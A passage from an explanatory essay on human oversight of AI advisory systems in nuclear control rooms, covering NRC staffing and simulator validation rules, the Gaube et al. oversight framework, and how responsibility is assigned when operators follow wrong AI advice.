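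The staffing rule for existing reactors has a similar purpose. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* explains that the NRC created the rule after Three Mile Island to ensure control rooms had enough licensed staff. Before the accident, it required only one operator at the controls and a senior operator at the plant or on call. In Skitka's experiments, a second crew member made no significant difference, although more staff can mean more people to notice an error.

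The NRC asks for evidence of how people and equipment perform together when it reviews new control rooms. Under its review guidance, NUREG-0711, crews work through realistic scenarios on a simulator to validate the complete design. The guidance predates today's language models, but a plant could include deliberately wrong model advice in the same kind of test.

The NRC completed a review of its regulations in 2024 and found them flexible enough to adapt to AI. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that verifying whether an AI system can be explained is more difficult. Explanations could make some errors easier to find, but they would not show how often operators follow wrong advice.

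Rules about operators being present may be less useful for new reactors. The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* describes designs in which one control centre would run several reactor modules. An operator watching many modules could have little time to check advice about each one. Regulators would then need to know how many problems an operator can handle at once, as well as how many operators are on duty.

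### Judging oversight by its results

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight in a way that does require results, judging its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law.

Under the framework, people monitoring a system need access to the right information, and they have to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is still possible and would help. An operator can fail at any of these points. For example, one who receives sound advice 20 seconds too late may understand everything but have no useful action left.

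Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight from oversight of the system over weeks or months. An operator can reject a recommendation but cannot see how often operators follow the assistant's advice across all shifts, or notice that a new model makes different mistakes. Someone else has to collect those figures and have the authority to change the gate, retrain staff or withdraw the assistant. A further layer of oversight covers compliance with laws and contracts.

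Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for recording who monitors what, when they should intervene and what could prevent them. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people had formal oversight duties and that each might leave the responsibility to the other. The trials show that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but they did not test whether using it reduces harm, the standard set in the researchers' own definition.

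### Responsibility without control

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a nominal human decision-maker can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and the company behind it.

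The problem can arise even when the operator is free to refuse. Ji (2026) notes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that a person may keep responsibility for the final decision while the system influences their attention and confidence. The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship could have refused, but the finished report gave them little reason to.

There is still a reasonable argument for holding operators responsible, because they are trained and paid to exercise judgement, are often the last people who can stop a mistake, and might check less if they expected no consequences. But this argument is convincing only if an operator in that position had a realistic chance of catching the error.

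A joint test of the gate and operator can help to settle whether an operator who followed wrong advice was at fault. If 30 of 40 licensed operators follow a wrong recommendation in the simulator, an operator who follows a similar one in a real event has behaved as most trained colleagues would. Disciplining that person would do little to prevent the next accident, and most of the responsibility would belong to whoever approved the assistant after seeing the result. If only two operators follow it, there is more reason to examine what the individual did. A company that never ran the test would lack this evidence and should not be able to use the operator's signature as a substitute.
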